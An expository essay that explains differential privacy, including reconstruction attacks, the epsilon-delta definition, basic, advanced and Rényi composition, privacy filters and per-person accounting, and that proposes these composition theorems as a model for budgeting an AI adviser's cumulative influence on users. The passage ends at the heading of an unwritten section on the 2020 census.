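# Budgeting an AI adviser's total influence: differential privacy's composition theorems as a model

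## What differential privacy promises and what epsilon measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what those statistics reveal about any one of them. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have all used versions of it. An organisation that follows the standard adds random noise to the statistics it publishes and keeps a running total of how much they could have leaked. The total matters because many organisations analyse the same people's data repeatedly, and several statistics together can reveal what no single one does.

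Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who pays for its staff's health insurance and so sees summary counts, such as how many employees currently receive prenatal care or cancer treatment. The counts name nobody, but they come out regularly, and the employer may notice that one rose on the day you joined or the day you took off for a medical appointment. In an example from Wu (2021), *Reconstruction Attacks*, 417 of the employees who joined before your start date have some stigmatising condition. Among those who joined by the end of that day, the count is 418. If nobody else started that day, the employer now knows that you have the condition. Withholding small counts does not stop this kind of attack, called a differencing attack, because 417 and 418 are both large. Averages have the same weakness. Fioretto,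 Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, imagine a firm that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 staff and then, after one more hire, an average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns $630,000.

An AI adviser raises a similar problem. It may give thousands of answers that each shift someone's view or choice very slightly, and together they could have a large effect that nobody would find by inspecting one answer. Whether privacy researchers' accounting methods could also track that total effect depends on what exactly they measure.

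### Why a little noise is not enough

Adding modest errors to the answers is not enough to protect privacy, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument. An attacker already knows the ordinary details (age, postcode and so on) of all n people in a dataset and wants to learn one secret yes-or-no fact about each. The attacker may ask only counting questions: how many of the people who fit a given description have a "yes"? Every answer is wrong by up to αn, where α is a small fraction.

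Suppose the attacker asks, for every possible subset of people, how many have the secret value "yes", then writes down any list of guesses that fits all the answers to within αn. That list is wrong about at most 4αn people. If it were wrong about more, then over 2αn of the mistakes would run in one direction, say a guess of "no" where the truth is "yes". One of the questions counted exactly those people, and for that question the true count and the count implied by the guesses would differ by more than 2αn. That is impossible, because both lie within αn of the answer the attacker received. So answers with 5% error reveal at least 80% of the secrets, and answers with 1% error reveal at least 96%, compared with about half from blind guessing.

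This version needs 2ⁿ questions, too many to ask about even a hundred people. Dinur and Nissim also had an attack that needs far fewer, a number of random questions roughly proportional to n. An ordinary linear-programming routine can then reconstruct the data as long as the errors stay well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. Even tiny tables can leak a lot. Wu gives the example of a census block with three men whose median age is 30 and whose mean age is 44. Knowing those three numbers reduces the possible combinations of ages from 341,376 to 30.

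Cohen and colleagues report that some of them reconstructed data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems whose designers hoped to block such attacks with less noise than the theory calls for. The Census Bureau carried out a much larger reconstruction in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. The general result, which Dwork and Aaron Roth named the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, is that "overly accurate" estimates of "too many" statistics completely destroy privacy (Dwork, 2022, *Differential privacy*). A curator can therefore give a few precise answers or many imprecise ones.

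### The definition

A *mechanism* is a randomised procedure that turns an input, here a dataset, into an output. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ only in one person's record. (Some authors add or remove the record and others change its contents; according to Dwork the choice rarely matters beyond a factor of two.) A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

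Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the mechanism's random draws. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Because D and D′ can swap places, it also holds in both directions, so adding or removing your record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. *Epsilon* (ε) is therefore the largest allowed natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, which makes the mechanism perfectly private but useless. Releasing an exact count fails at every ε, because a result of 418 can have probability one on one dataset and zero on its neighbour, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero.

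Many practical systems use a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with a small extra allowance:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Delta* (δ) is, roughly, a small probability that the epsilon bound fails. Steinke gives a δ of at most 10⁻⁶ and an ε of about 1 as typical values. Delta has to be tiny because the formula doesn't limit how bad the failure can be. Dwork's example is a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

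### One noisy count, worked through

In the insurer example, the number of employees with the condition might be 418 if the data include your record and 417 if they do not. Before publishing the count, the insurer adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose height at x is 1/(2b) × e^(−|x|/b). The scale b sets the spread. For a count, the insurer chooses b = 1/ε, so ε = 0.1 gives a scale of 10.

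Suppose the published figure is 425. With your record in the data, the noise must have been +7, which has a likelihood proportional to e^(−0.7). Without your record, the noise must have been +8, which has a likelihood proportional to e^(−0.8). The ratio of the first likelihood to the second is e^0.1, or about 1.105. Every output of 418 or more gives this ratio, every output of 417 or less gives its inverse, and outputs between 417 and 418 give ratios between those two. The ratio never falls outside this range because the two true counts differ by only one.

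The *privacy loss* is the logarithm of the ratio for the output that occurred. It is random, and epsilon caps it. Here it runs from −0.1 to +0.1, but when your record is in the data it averages only about 0.005, because positive and negative losses nearly cancel. The sharper composition theorems are tighter because they take into account the gap between the cap and the average.

The noise costs accuracy. Fioretto and colleagues prove a bound from which it follows that, 95% of the time, the error on a count is at most about 3/ε: some 30 people at ε = 0.1 and 3 people at ε = 1. A figure that may be off by 30 will do for planning a health budget. It will not do for a differencing attack, because the employer who subtracts one noisy count from the next is looking for a difference of 1 under noise with a standard deviation of 20. (Publishing both counts can cost up to 2ε.)

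### Epsilon as a limit on odds

Someone may want to know which of the two datasets is the real one. By Bayes' rule, their odds after seeing the output equal their odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Differential privacy caps that ratio, so their odds can change by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction, whatever they already know and however much computing power they have.

| ε | e^ε | A 50% belief can rise to at most | A 1% belief can rise to at most |
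|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.010 | 50.25% | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.10% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73.1% | 2.67% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The scale is exponential, so a tenfold increase in ε has very different effects at the top and bottom of the table. At 0.01 the observer learns next to nothing about you. At 10 the guarantee allows near certainty, although a particular mechanism may leak much less than that. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, suggested values between 1/1000 and 1 as a rule of thumb and noted that guidelines for the choice did not yet exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since published advice on judging vendors' claims in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST observed that the lack of standards had made the technology harder to adopt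 well.

Epsilon measures how much difference including a person's data can make, so it does not count harm that would happen either way. Nissim and colleagues give the example of Gertrude, aged 65, who pays $1,000 a year for a $100,000 life insurance policy. A medical study finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so her insurer doubles its estimate of her chance of dying within the year, from 1% to 2%, and raises her premium to $2,000. This happens whether or not she took part in the study, and differential privacy does nothing to prevent it. It does limit the extra harm from her own record. If her tests had shown a 50% chance of a fatal stroke and the raw data had reached the insurer, she might have paid more than $50,000. With the results published at ε = 0.01, her participation can raise the estimate from 2% to at most 2.02%, and the premium to $2,020.

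### Sensitivity, post-processing and groups

Noise of scale 1/ε works for a count because one person can change the count by at most 1. This largest possible change is called the *sensitivity*, and the Laplace recipe uses a scale of sensitivity divided by ε. For the average age of 10,000 people, with ages from 0 to 100, one person can change the result by at most 0.01 years. At ε = 0.5 the scale is therefore 0.02, and the published average is within about 0.06 years of the true one 95% of the time. Statistics about large groups can thus lose very little accuracy. The method needs a known limit on how much one person's data can change the result, so it can't be used for an average of salaries with no ceiling until a cap is set.

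*Post-processing* is the rule that nothing done with an output can weaken its guarantee, provided that nobody goes back to the raw data. This holds because any event about the processed result corresponds to some event about the original output, and the bound already covers all of those. Older methods of anonymizing data lack this property. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and matched the two to identify the governor's records. Six people in the city shared his birth date, three of them were men, and one lived in his zip code. With a differentially private release, no second dataset, including one that does not exist yet, could raise the loss above ε.

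The guarantee weakens when several people's records change together. Changing k people's records one at a time takes k steps, each of which adds at most ε to the bound, so the bound for the group is kε. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 for a family of five, 1 for ten people and 10 for a hundred. The table above shows that a bound of 10 gives almost no protection. Nissim and colleagues treat this weakening as a deliberate choice, since a researcher who could learn nothing about any hundred people could not learn much about the population either. But a small ε for each person still allows a very large effect across a crowd, which may be the main worry for an adviser with millions of users.

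### The blanks an influence budget must fill

Steinke compares the total epsilon to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Anyone budgeting an adviser's influence in a similar way has to settle five things that privacy researchers have already settled for data.

1. What is protected. For a dataset it is one person's record. For an adviser it might be one decision, everything that one user believes, or the result of an election, and the group bound suggests that protection for one of these will not stretch far towards the next.

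2. Which two worlds are compared. Gertrude's case turns entirely on this. Good advice is supposed to change what people do, so a comparison between having the adviser and having none would charge the budget for every useful answer.

3. Who adds the randomness. A trusted curator can hold the raw data and add noise to the totals, or each person can add noise before handing anything over. In a survey technique from 1965 called randomised response, each respondent flips a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads lets a second coin choose the answer. People with the secret trait say yes three times in four and people without it one time in four, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody has to trust the surveyor, but the error in a count grows with √n, which for 10,000 people makes it something like a hundred times larger than a curator's. An adviser whom users suspect of steering them is a poor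 candidate for the role of curator.

4. Who keeps the account. In another of Nissim and colleagues' stories, two professors each publish a harmless figure about the same first-year class, a month apart, and together they expose a student who has dropped out. Neither knew about the other's article. The remedy in the story is a single portal through which every question about the student records must pass. People who take advice from several systems, and also from their friends, have no such portal.

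5. What happens when the budget is spent. An analyst with a total of 0.1 who has run studies at 0.01 and 0.02 has 0.07 left, and once that is gone any further study risks breaking the policy. A statistical database can simply stop answering. If an adviser did the same, it would leave somebody without help, possibly halfway through a decision.

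## One database, many queries: basic, advanced and Rényi composition

The analyst with a total budget of 0.1, who had run studies at 0.01 and 0.02, subtracted to find what was left. *Composition* is the general name for combining the guarantees of separate answers into one guarantee for all of them together. Simple addition is always safe, but over a long series of answers it can overstate the leak tenfold or more. An influence budget would have the same problem, because an adviser gives thousands of answers, and adding up the worst case for each would use up the budget after very few.

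To compare the three kinds of composition, suppose a curator holds the health insurer's records and answers 100 counting questions about them. The curator adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to each answer, as in the insurer's count, which gives each answer an ε of 0.1. The curator accepts a δ of 10⁻⁶ for the whole series and wants to know what ε to promise for it.

### Adding the epsilons

Basic composition gives 10, the sum of the epsilons. The proof takes a few lines. The curator draws fresh noise for each answer, so the probability of a whole series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Compare two neighbouring datasets D and D′, and write r₁, r₂ and so on for the likelihood ratio of each answer. Then

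Pr[whole series on D] / Pr[whole series on D′] = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀₀.

Each ratio is between e^(−0.1) and e^0.1. Because 100 × 0.1 = 10, the product of all 100 ratios is between e^(−10) and e^10. The exponents still add if the answers have different epsilons. Deltas add as well, so k answers that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy.

The proof also holds when the answers come from different curators. Steinke points out that organisations holding data on the same people need not coordinate for their guarantees to combine. If the two professors had published differentially private figures, their student's total exposure could not have exceeded the sum of the two epsilons, although somebody would still have had to notice if that sum was getting large.

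A total ε of 10 guarantees almost no privacy, as the earlier table of odds showed. To guarantee a total of 1 by this method, the curator would have to answer each question at ε = 0.01, with errors of up to about 300 people on every count.

### Why the plain sum cannot be improved without delta

Steinke gives an example in which the total ε really is 10. Suppose all 100 questions count groups you belong to, so every true count is one higher with your record than without it, and every published figure is at or above the count with your record. Each answer then has a ratio of exactly e^0.1, as the published figure of 425 did in the insurer example. The whole series has a ratio of exactly e^10, so no smaller ε satisfies the definition.

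The curator can guarantee a smaller total by knowing more about the questions. If nobody belongs to more than 20 of the 100 groups, at least 80 of the counts are the same with or without any given person, and the total is 2.

Without such knowledge, the curator can still calculate how likely the bad case is. All 100 noise draws must be positive, and each has a probability of one half, so the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Pure ε-differential privacy counts this event in full, but a curator who already accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure has no reason to count it. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, note that the plain sum is exact for some mechanisms if the curator allows no extra δ, and that a slightly larger δ allows a much smaller ε.

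### The total loss as a random sum

To see how much smaller, it helps to follow the privacy loss, which varies at random from one answer to the next. Let P be the distribution of a mechanism's output with your record in the data and Q the distribution without it. For an output y drawn from P, the loss is

Z = ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

Taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum, so the loss from 100 answers is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z₁₀₀. Basic composition replaces every term with its cap of 0.1, but the terms vary and many are negative, so they mostly cancel.

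Kairouz and colleagues proved that, for any given pair of neighbouring datasets, one can reproduce the output of every ε-differentially private mechanism by processing the result of a single randomised response, the coin-flip survey technique. By the post-processing rule, no such mechanism leaks more than that randomised response does. The worst case for the curator's 100 answers is therefore 100 tosses of a coin that lands on "in" 52.5% of the time (e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1)) if your record is in the data and 47.5% of the time if it is not. Each "in" is a loss of +0.1 and each "out" a loss of −0.1.

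If your record is in the data, the 100 tosses produce an average of 52.5 "ins" and 47.5 "outs", for a total loss of 0.5. The standard deviation of the total is about 1. Reaching 10 would take 100 "ins" in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. A total above 5.8 needs at least 79 "ins", which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that an attacker trying to tell whether someone is in the database can do no better than add up the losses and say "in" when the total passes some threshold. An attacker willing to wrongly say "in" for 5% of the people who are absent would correctly identify only about a quarter of those who are present. So 100 answers at ε = 0.1 do leak information, but typically far less than a total ε of 10 suggests.

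For a given ε, δ is exactly the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) over the possible outputs. An output whose loss Z is far above ε counts as almost a full failure, while one whose loss exceeds ε by 0.2 counts as only 18% of one. The probability that Z exceeds ε is therefore an upper bound on δ, and the proofs below use it as one.

### Why the average loss is so small

The saving depends on the average loss being about ε²/2, far below the cap of ε. This follows from the fact that the average of e^(−Z) is exactly 1 for any mechanism. Since e^(−Z) equals Q(y)/P(y), averaging it over outputs drawn from P adds up the probabilities in Q, which sum to 1.

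Now suppose the loss were always +0.1. The average of e^(−Z) would be 0.905, which contradicts the identity. Some outputs must have negative losses, and because no loss can go below −0.1, those outputs have to be nearly as common as the positive ones. For the coin, if p is the chance of a positive loss, then

p × e^(−0.1) + (1 − p) × e^0.1 = 1,

which gives p = 0.525 and an average loss of 0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.005. Steinke shows that the average is never above ε²/2 for any ε-differentially private mechanism.

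The argument works only if the loss is bounded both above and below. If the loss were capped at +0.1 but had no lower limit, a mechanism could have a loss of almost 0.1 nearly every time and still satisfy the identity through one very rare output with a hugely negative loss. Its total loss would then grow as fast as the plain sum.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, the 2010 paper that introduced advanced composition, used a slightly looser bound on the average, ε(e^ε − 1), or 0.0105 here. It too has a short proof. Take the average loss when your record is in the data and add the average loss when it is out, with P and Q swapped. Neither can be negative, so each is at most their sum, which works out as

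Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The logarithm is at most ε in absolute value. The difference between P(y) and Q(y) is at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller of the two, and these smaller values sum to at most 1 over all y. Multiplying these bounds gives ε(e^ε − 1). This bounds two averages together, so it is about twice as large as needed for either one.

Over k answers, the average total loss grows like kε²/2 and its random spread grows like ε√k. For the curator these are 0.5 and 1, both far below the 10 given by basic composition.

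### Advanced composition

The remaining step is to bound how far the total can stray above its average. Dwork and colleagues used Azuma's inequality, which limits the chance of a long lucky run. If each of k steps lies between −ε and ε, the chance that their sum exceeds its average by more than t × ε√k is at most e^(−t²/2). Setting that chance to 10⁻⁶ gives t = √(2 ln 10⁶), or about 5.26. Adding the average back in produces the advanced composition theorem. For any δ above zero, k answers that each satisfy ε-differential privacy together satisfy (ε_total, δ)-differential privacy with

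ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For the running example, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, so the total is 6.31 instead of 10. Using ε²/2 for the average instead of the looser bound reduces the second term to 0.5 and the total to 5.76. If the individual answers have their own δs, those still add to the total δ.

The improvement is larger for a longer series. Suppose the curator wants a total of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶. For 100 questions, basic composition requires noise of scale 100 on each answer, and the sharper formula requires 54. For 10,000 questions, basic composition requires 10,000 and the sharper formula 535. The noise needed per answer grows with the number of questions under basic composition, and with the square root of that number under the sharper formula.

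When the answers have different epsilons, the sharper version replaces kε² with the sum of the squared epsilons, so one answer at ε = 1 adds as much to that sum as a hundred answers at 0.1. If the curator gave an answer at ε = 1 after the hundred at 0.1, the total would rise from 5.76 to 8.43. Large answers therefore count for more, relative to small ones, than they do in the plain sum, which would matter for an adviser who is nearly neutral most of the time and pushes hard once.

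### When each question depends on the last answer

So far, the 100 questions could all have been chosen before the curator answered any of them. Real analysts look at one answer and then decide what to ask next, and almost every conversation with an adviser works this way. An attacker could exploit this by steering later questions towards whatever earlier answers suggested.

Dwork and colleagues modelled a very strong version of this attacker with a game. In each round the attacker, who has seen all the earlier outputs, chooses two neighbouring datasets and any ε-differentially private mechanism, and receives the mechanism's output on one of the two datasets. A hidden bit, fixed for the whole game, determines which one. In their example, the attacker always offers one dataset containing Bob's data and another in which junk replaces it. The hidden bit then determines whether Bob's data go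 into every release throughout his life or into none, and Bob's guarantee is that the attacker can barely tell which.

Both basic and advanced composition hold in this game, with the same numbers. The losses are no longer independent, because an early output can affect which mechanism comes next. But whatever has happened so far, the next loss still lies between −ε and ε, and its average is still at most ε²/2. Azuma's inequality does not require anything more. (The theorems do assume that the number of answers and the ε of each are fixed in advance, so an analyst who chooses these along the way needs a stopping rule with its own proof.)

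### Rényi accounting

Advanced composition is awkward to apply more than once because it gives a different ε for every δ the curator might choose. Combining one series of answers with another means choosing an (ε, δ) pair for each, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed keeping a different total and converting it to ε and δ only at the end.

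That total uses the *Rényi divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It has an adjustable setting, the order α, which is greater than 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[e^((α−1)Z)].

Here Z is the privacy loss and E is the average over outputs drawn from P. Since e^Z is the likelihood ratio, the formula raises that ratio to a power, averages it, and takes a logarithm to return to the scale of Z. A mechanism satisfies (α, ε)-*Rényi differential privacy* if this divergence is at most ε for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

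The order α controls how much weight rare, very revealing outputs receive. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average privacy loss, which statisticians call the *KL divergence*. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the maximum loss, which is the ε of the original definition.

The average loss alone is a poor measure of privacy because it can hide rare, large losses. Suppose a mechanism produces, once in a thousand times, an output 148 times as likely with your record as without it, and otherwise reveals almost nothing. Its average loss is about 0.004, lower than that of the curator's noisy count. At order 6.3, however, its Rényi loss is about 3.7, compared with at most about 0.03 for the noisy count. Steinke points out that a limit on KL divergence low enough to exclude bad mechanisms would also exclude good ones.

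At any fixed order α, Rényi losses add just as epsilons do. If two answers are independent, the average of e^((α−1)(Z₁+Z₂)) is the product of the averages of e^((α−1)Z₁) and e^((α−1)Z₂), and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the second question depends on the first answer, the average for the second answer still stays under its own limit whatever the first answer was, so the sum of the two limits still bounds the total loss.

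**Converting back.** By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity has at most a δ chance of exceeding 1/δ times its average. Applied to e^((α−1)Z), this means that a mechanism satisfying (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy also satisfies ordinary (ε′, δ)-differential privacy with

ε′ = ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The conversion adds the last term. That term is infinite at α = 1, so this conversion gives no guarantee from a limit on the average alone.

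**Choosing the order.** An answer that satisfies ε-differential privacy has a Rényi loss of at most αε²/2 at order α. For the curator's 100 answers the total is therefore α/2, which rises with the order, while the price of converting falls. The curator computes both at several orders and uses whichever gives the smallest result:

| Order α | Rényi total, 100 answers | Price of converting at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Resulting ε |
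|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 13.82 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.61 | 6.61 |
| 6.3 | 3.15 | 2.61 | 5.76 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.54 | 6.54 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.73 | 10.7 |

The best order is about 6.3, which gives 5.76, the same as the sharper version of advanced composition. Mironov's short proof gives a per-answer loss of 2αε², four times as large as the one used here, and with it the curator would get 12.5, which is worse than simply adding. The tighter constant comes from a more involved proof by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke.

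Their paper, *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), simplified an earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum and covers all orders with one number. A mechanism satisfies ρ-*concentrated differential privacy* if its Rényi loss is at most ρα at every order α above 1. An ε-differentially private answer has ρ = ε²/2, the ρ's add up, and the conversion with the best order already built in is

ε′ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

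The curator's ρ is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, and the formula again gives 5.76. Bun and Steinke remark that the 2010 proof of advanced composition used these ideas implicitly.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, shows why Rényi accounting is useful. Its privacy loss has no cap, so it doesn't satisfy ε-differential privacy for any ε, and accounting that starts from each answer's epsilon can't handle it. Very large losses are extremely rare, though, and for a count the Rényi loss at order α is exactly α/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the curator replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, about 14, the ρ for each answer would be 0.0025 and the total ε for 100 answers would be about 4.0 instead of 5.76.

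Mironov's definition also rules out Dwork's example of a mechanism that occasionally publishes the entire dataset, because that mechanism's Rényi loss is infinite at every order above 1. ε and δ alone do not distinguish it from a mechanism whose protection weakens a little on rare occasions.

### How close these totals are to the truth

The curator's 5.76 is still an overestimate. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact optimum for answers with equal epsilons by working out what the 100 coin tosses reveal, and for the running example it is about 4.8. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, Murtagh and Vadhan (2015) proved that computing the exact optimum for unequal epsilons is #P-complete, which makes it one of a class of counting problems for which nobody expects a fast method. They also gave a fast approximation that can be as accurate as the user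 likes.

Researchers can sometimes lower the total further by using extra facts about each answer. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a result by Ghazi and colleagues for mechanisms that limit the difference between the probabilities of any set of outputs, as well as their ratio. The resulting totals are lower than the best possible using ε and δ alone.

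Analysts may also query a dataset through several interactive mechanisms at once, switching between them. Lyu (2022) showed in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* that an attacker gains no advantage by interleaving questions to independent mechanisms, so the sequential totals still apply when analysts collude.

### Short series and very long ones

The square-root saving is useful only within a certain range. The table below gives the total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ for different numbers of answers.

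| Answers | ε for each | Plain sum | 2010 formula | Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 35 | 0.1 | 3.50 | 3.48 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 6.31 | 5.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 158 | 103 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.26 | 5.76 |

For fewer than about 35 answers, the plain sum gives a tighter bound than the 2010 formula. The formula allows about 5.26 standard deviations for a one-in-a-million run of bad luck, which is more than the worst possible loss over a short series. Every bound in the table is valid, so a curator can compute them all and quote the lowest.

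At 10,000 answers the plain sum is far too pessimistic, but even the Rényi total of 103 is too large to be a useful guarantee. A better formula will not fix this, because the average loss grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number. The average therefore eventually far exceeds the spread. After 10,000 answers at ε = 0.1, the total loss in the coin example has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so an attacker would be almost certain.

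A simple example shows the same thing. Suppose an analyst asks for the same count 10,000 times and averages the replies, each with fresh noise of scale 10. Each reply has a standard deviation of about 14, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A difference of one person is then about seven standard deviations, which is easy to detect. With 100 replies, the standard deviation of the average is 1.4, and one person is still fairly well hidden.

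The curator has to lower ε to 0.01 per question to answer 10,000 questions at the total of 5.76 that 100 questions used. A hundred times as many questions requires ten times as much noise per answer, with errors of up to about 300 people instead of 30. The plain sum would require a hundred times as much noise. An error of 300 hardly matters for a count over millions of people, but it makes the answers useless for a company with 400 affected employees.

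Someone who asks an adviser 28 questions a day asks more than 10,000 in a year. If each answer satisfied ε = 0.1 with respect to whatever the budget protects, the protected thing could change the probability of any one answer by about 10.5%, and these changes could total about 100 over the year. Keeping the year's total to 5.76 would require limiting the change to about 1% per answer.

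## Privacy budgets in use: stopping rules, the 2020 US Census and Apple

The composition theorems give a total once the curator has fixed the number of answers and the ε of each, but analysts rarely know either in advance. Someone studying the insurer's records might plan five questions, find something odd in the third answer and ask forty more, or decide that one count has to be far more precise than the rest. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, call this an "important and generally overlooked caveat" to the composition theorems of the time. In one of their examples, an analyst keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. Each answer uses a known ε, but the search could take ten questions or ten thousand, so nobody can state the total beforehand.

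Waiting until the analyst stops and then putting the actual number of answers into the formula works for the plain sum, because no answer can add more than its own ε to the privacy loss, however the analyst chose the question. It doesn't work for advanced composition, because the theorem's δ covers only one stopping point, fixed in advance. An attacker who watches the loss and decides when to stop has a new chance after every answer to stop with a loss above the bound. Experimenters have the same problem when they test repeatedly. Someone who tests for an effect at the 5% level after each of 100 observations has about a 37% chance of finding one that isn't there.

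### Filters: a limit set beforehand

Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools. A *privacy filter* is a rule that stops answering before a preset total loss is exceeded, even when the analyst chooses the questions and their costs along the way. The simplest one adds up the epsilons and continues as long as

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t ≤ ε_total.

The sum includes the current question, so the curator checks the sum before answering. With a total budget of 1, an analyst might use 0.1, then 0.1, then 0.5 on an interesting question. The filter would then block a question at 0.4, but the analyst could ask it again with more noise, at 0.3.

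Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, found a filter that keeps the square-root saving. The curator picks a limit ρ and continues as long as

(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_t²)/2 ≤ ρ.

This limit converts to a total ε by the same formula as when the analyst fixes everything in advance, provided that the curator chooses ρ first. For the insurer's total of 5.76, ρ is 0.5, so the squared epsilons may add up to at most 1. A hundred answers at 0.1 use exactly that. An analyst could instead take 50 answers at 0.1, then one more precise answer at 0.5, and have enough left for 25 more at 0.1. Adding the epsilons in that sequence would give 8.0 instead of 5.76.

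The proof is easiest to see in the Rényi version in Feldman and Zrnic's *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2020). Fix an order α and write c₁, c₂ and so on for the Rényi loss of each answer at that order. The curator gives an answer only if the Rényi losses, including that answer's, add up to at most B. After each answer, take e^((α−1)Z), where Z is the total privacy loss so far, and divide it by e^((α−1)(c₁+…+c_t)). Each new answer multiplies the numerator by a factor that averages at most e^((α−1)c_t) and the denominator by exactly e^((α−1)c_t), so the fraction, which starts at 1, never grows on average. By the optional stopping theorem, no rule for when to stop can raise the average of such a quantity, just as no quitting rule turns a losing casino game into a winning one. The average is therefore still at most 1 when the answers stop. The Rényi losses then add up to at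 most B, so e^((α−1)Z) averages at most e^((α−1)B), which is (α, B)-Rényi differential privacy.

Since the insurer's 5.76 is an overestimate, a curator might prefer to compute the exact total after each question and stop when it reaches the limit. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, proved that this widely used rule can let the privacy loss exceed the limit. The rule is safe for every possible budget only if, of any two series of answers the analyst could ask for, one is at least as revealing as the other in every respect. Otherwise, for some budgets, the analyst can look at the early answers and then choose whichever kind of question will reveal more. Even answers that satisfy plain ε-differential privacy fail this condition once an analyst combines several of them. However, the real ε and δ exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows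 slowly with the number of rounds.

### Odometers: a running total with no limit

The second tool, a *privacy odometer*, gives an upper bound on the loss so far after every answer, but doesn't stop the queries. With probability 1 − δ, all of these bounds hold at once. They are a little looser than a filter's because they must hold even if the analyst stops at the worst moment. Rogers and colleagues proved that this extra looseness is unavoidable in some cases.

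One of the odometers that Whitehouse and colleagues built works as follows. Let V be the sum of the squared epsilons so far, and choose a constant γ that decides where the bound is tightest. The reading is

√(2(V + γ) × ln(√((V + γ)/γ)/δ)) + V/2.

With γ = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ and answers at ε = 0.1, it gives 2.1 after 10 answers, 6.2 after 100 and 23.2 after 1,000. Formulas that assume a fixed number of answers give 1.7, 5.8 and 21.6. The gap is small enough that a curator can keep a reliable record without knowing how long the questions will continue.

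### One account per person

All these rules charge everybody for the worst case. When the insurer counts employees with diabetes, the published figure reveals nothing about the record of someone who was never in that group, yet the shared account falls by the full cost. Feldman and Zrnic keep a separate account for each person instead. If the curator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a count, the answer costs person i

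α/(2σ²) if the count includes them, and 0 if it does not.

The curator uses that person's record as long as their own privacy losses total at most B, and then leaves it out of every later answer.

Suppose σ is about 14 and the limit on each account corresponds to a total ε of about 4.0. An ordinary filter would shut the database after 100 questions. With individual accounts, each employee can appear in 100 counts, so someone who belonged to three of the first thousand groups has used 3% of their allowance. The privacy guarantee holds however many questions are asked, but the counts leave out people whose accounts have run out, so the published totals are too low when there are many such people.

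A person's remaining privacy budget depends on their record, so the curator can't publish that budget or even announce who has dropped out. Feldman and Zrnic add that each user's own device could run the filter and stop responding when the budget runs out.

### The 2020 census

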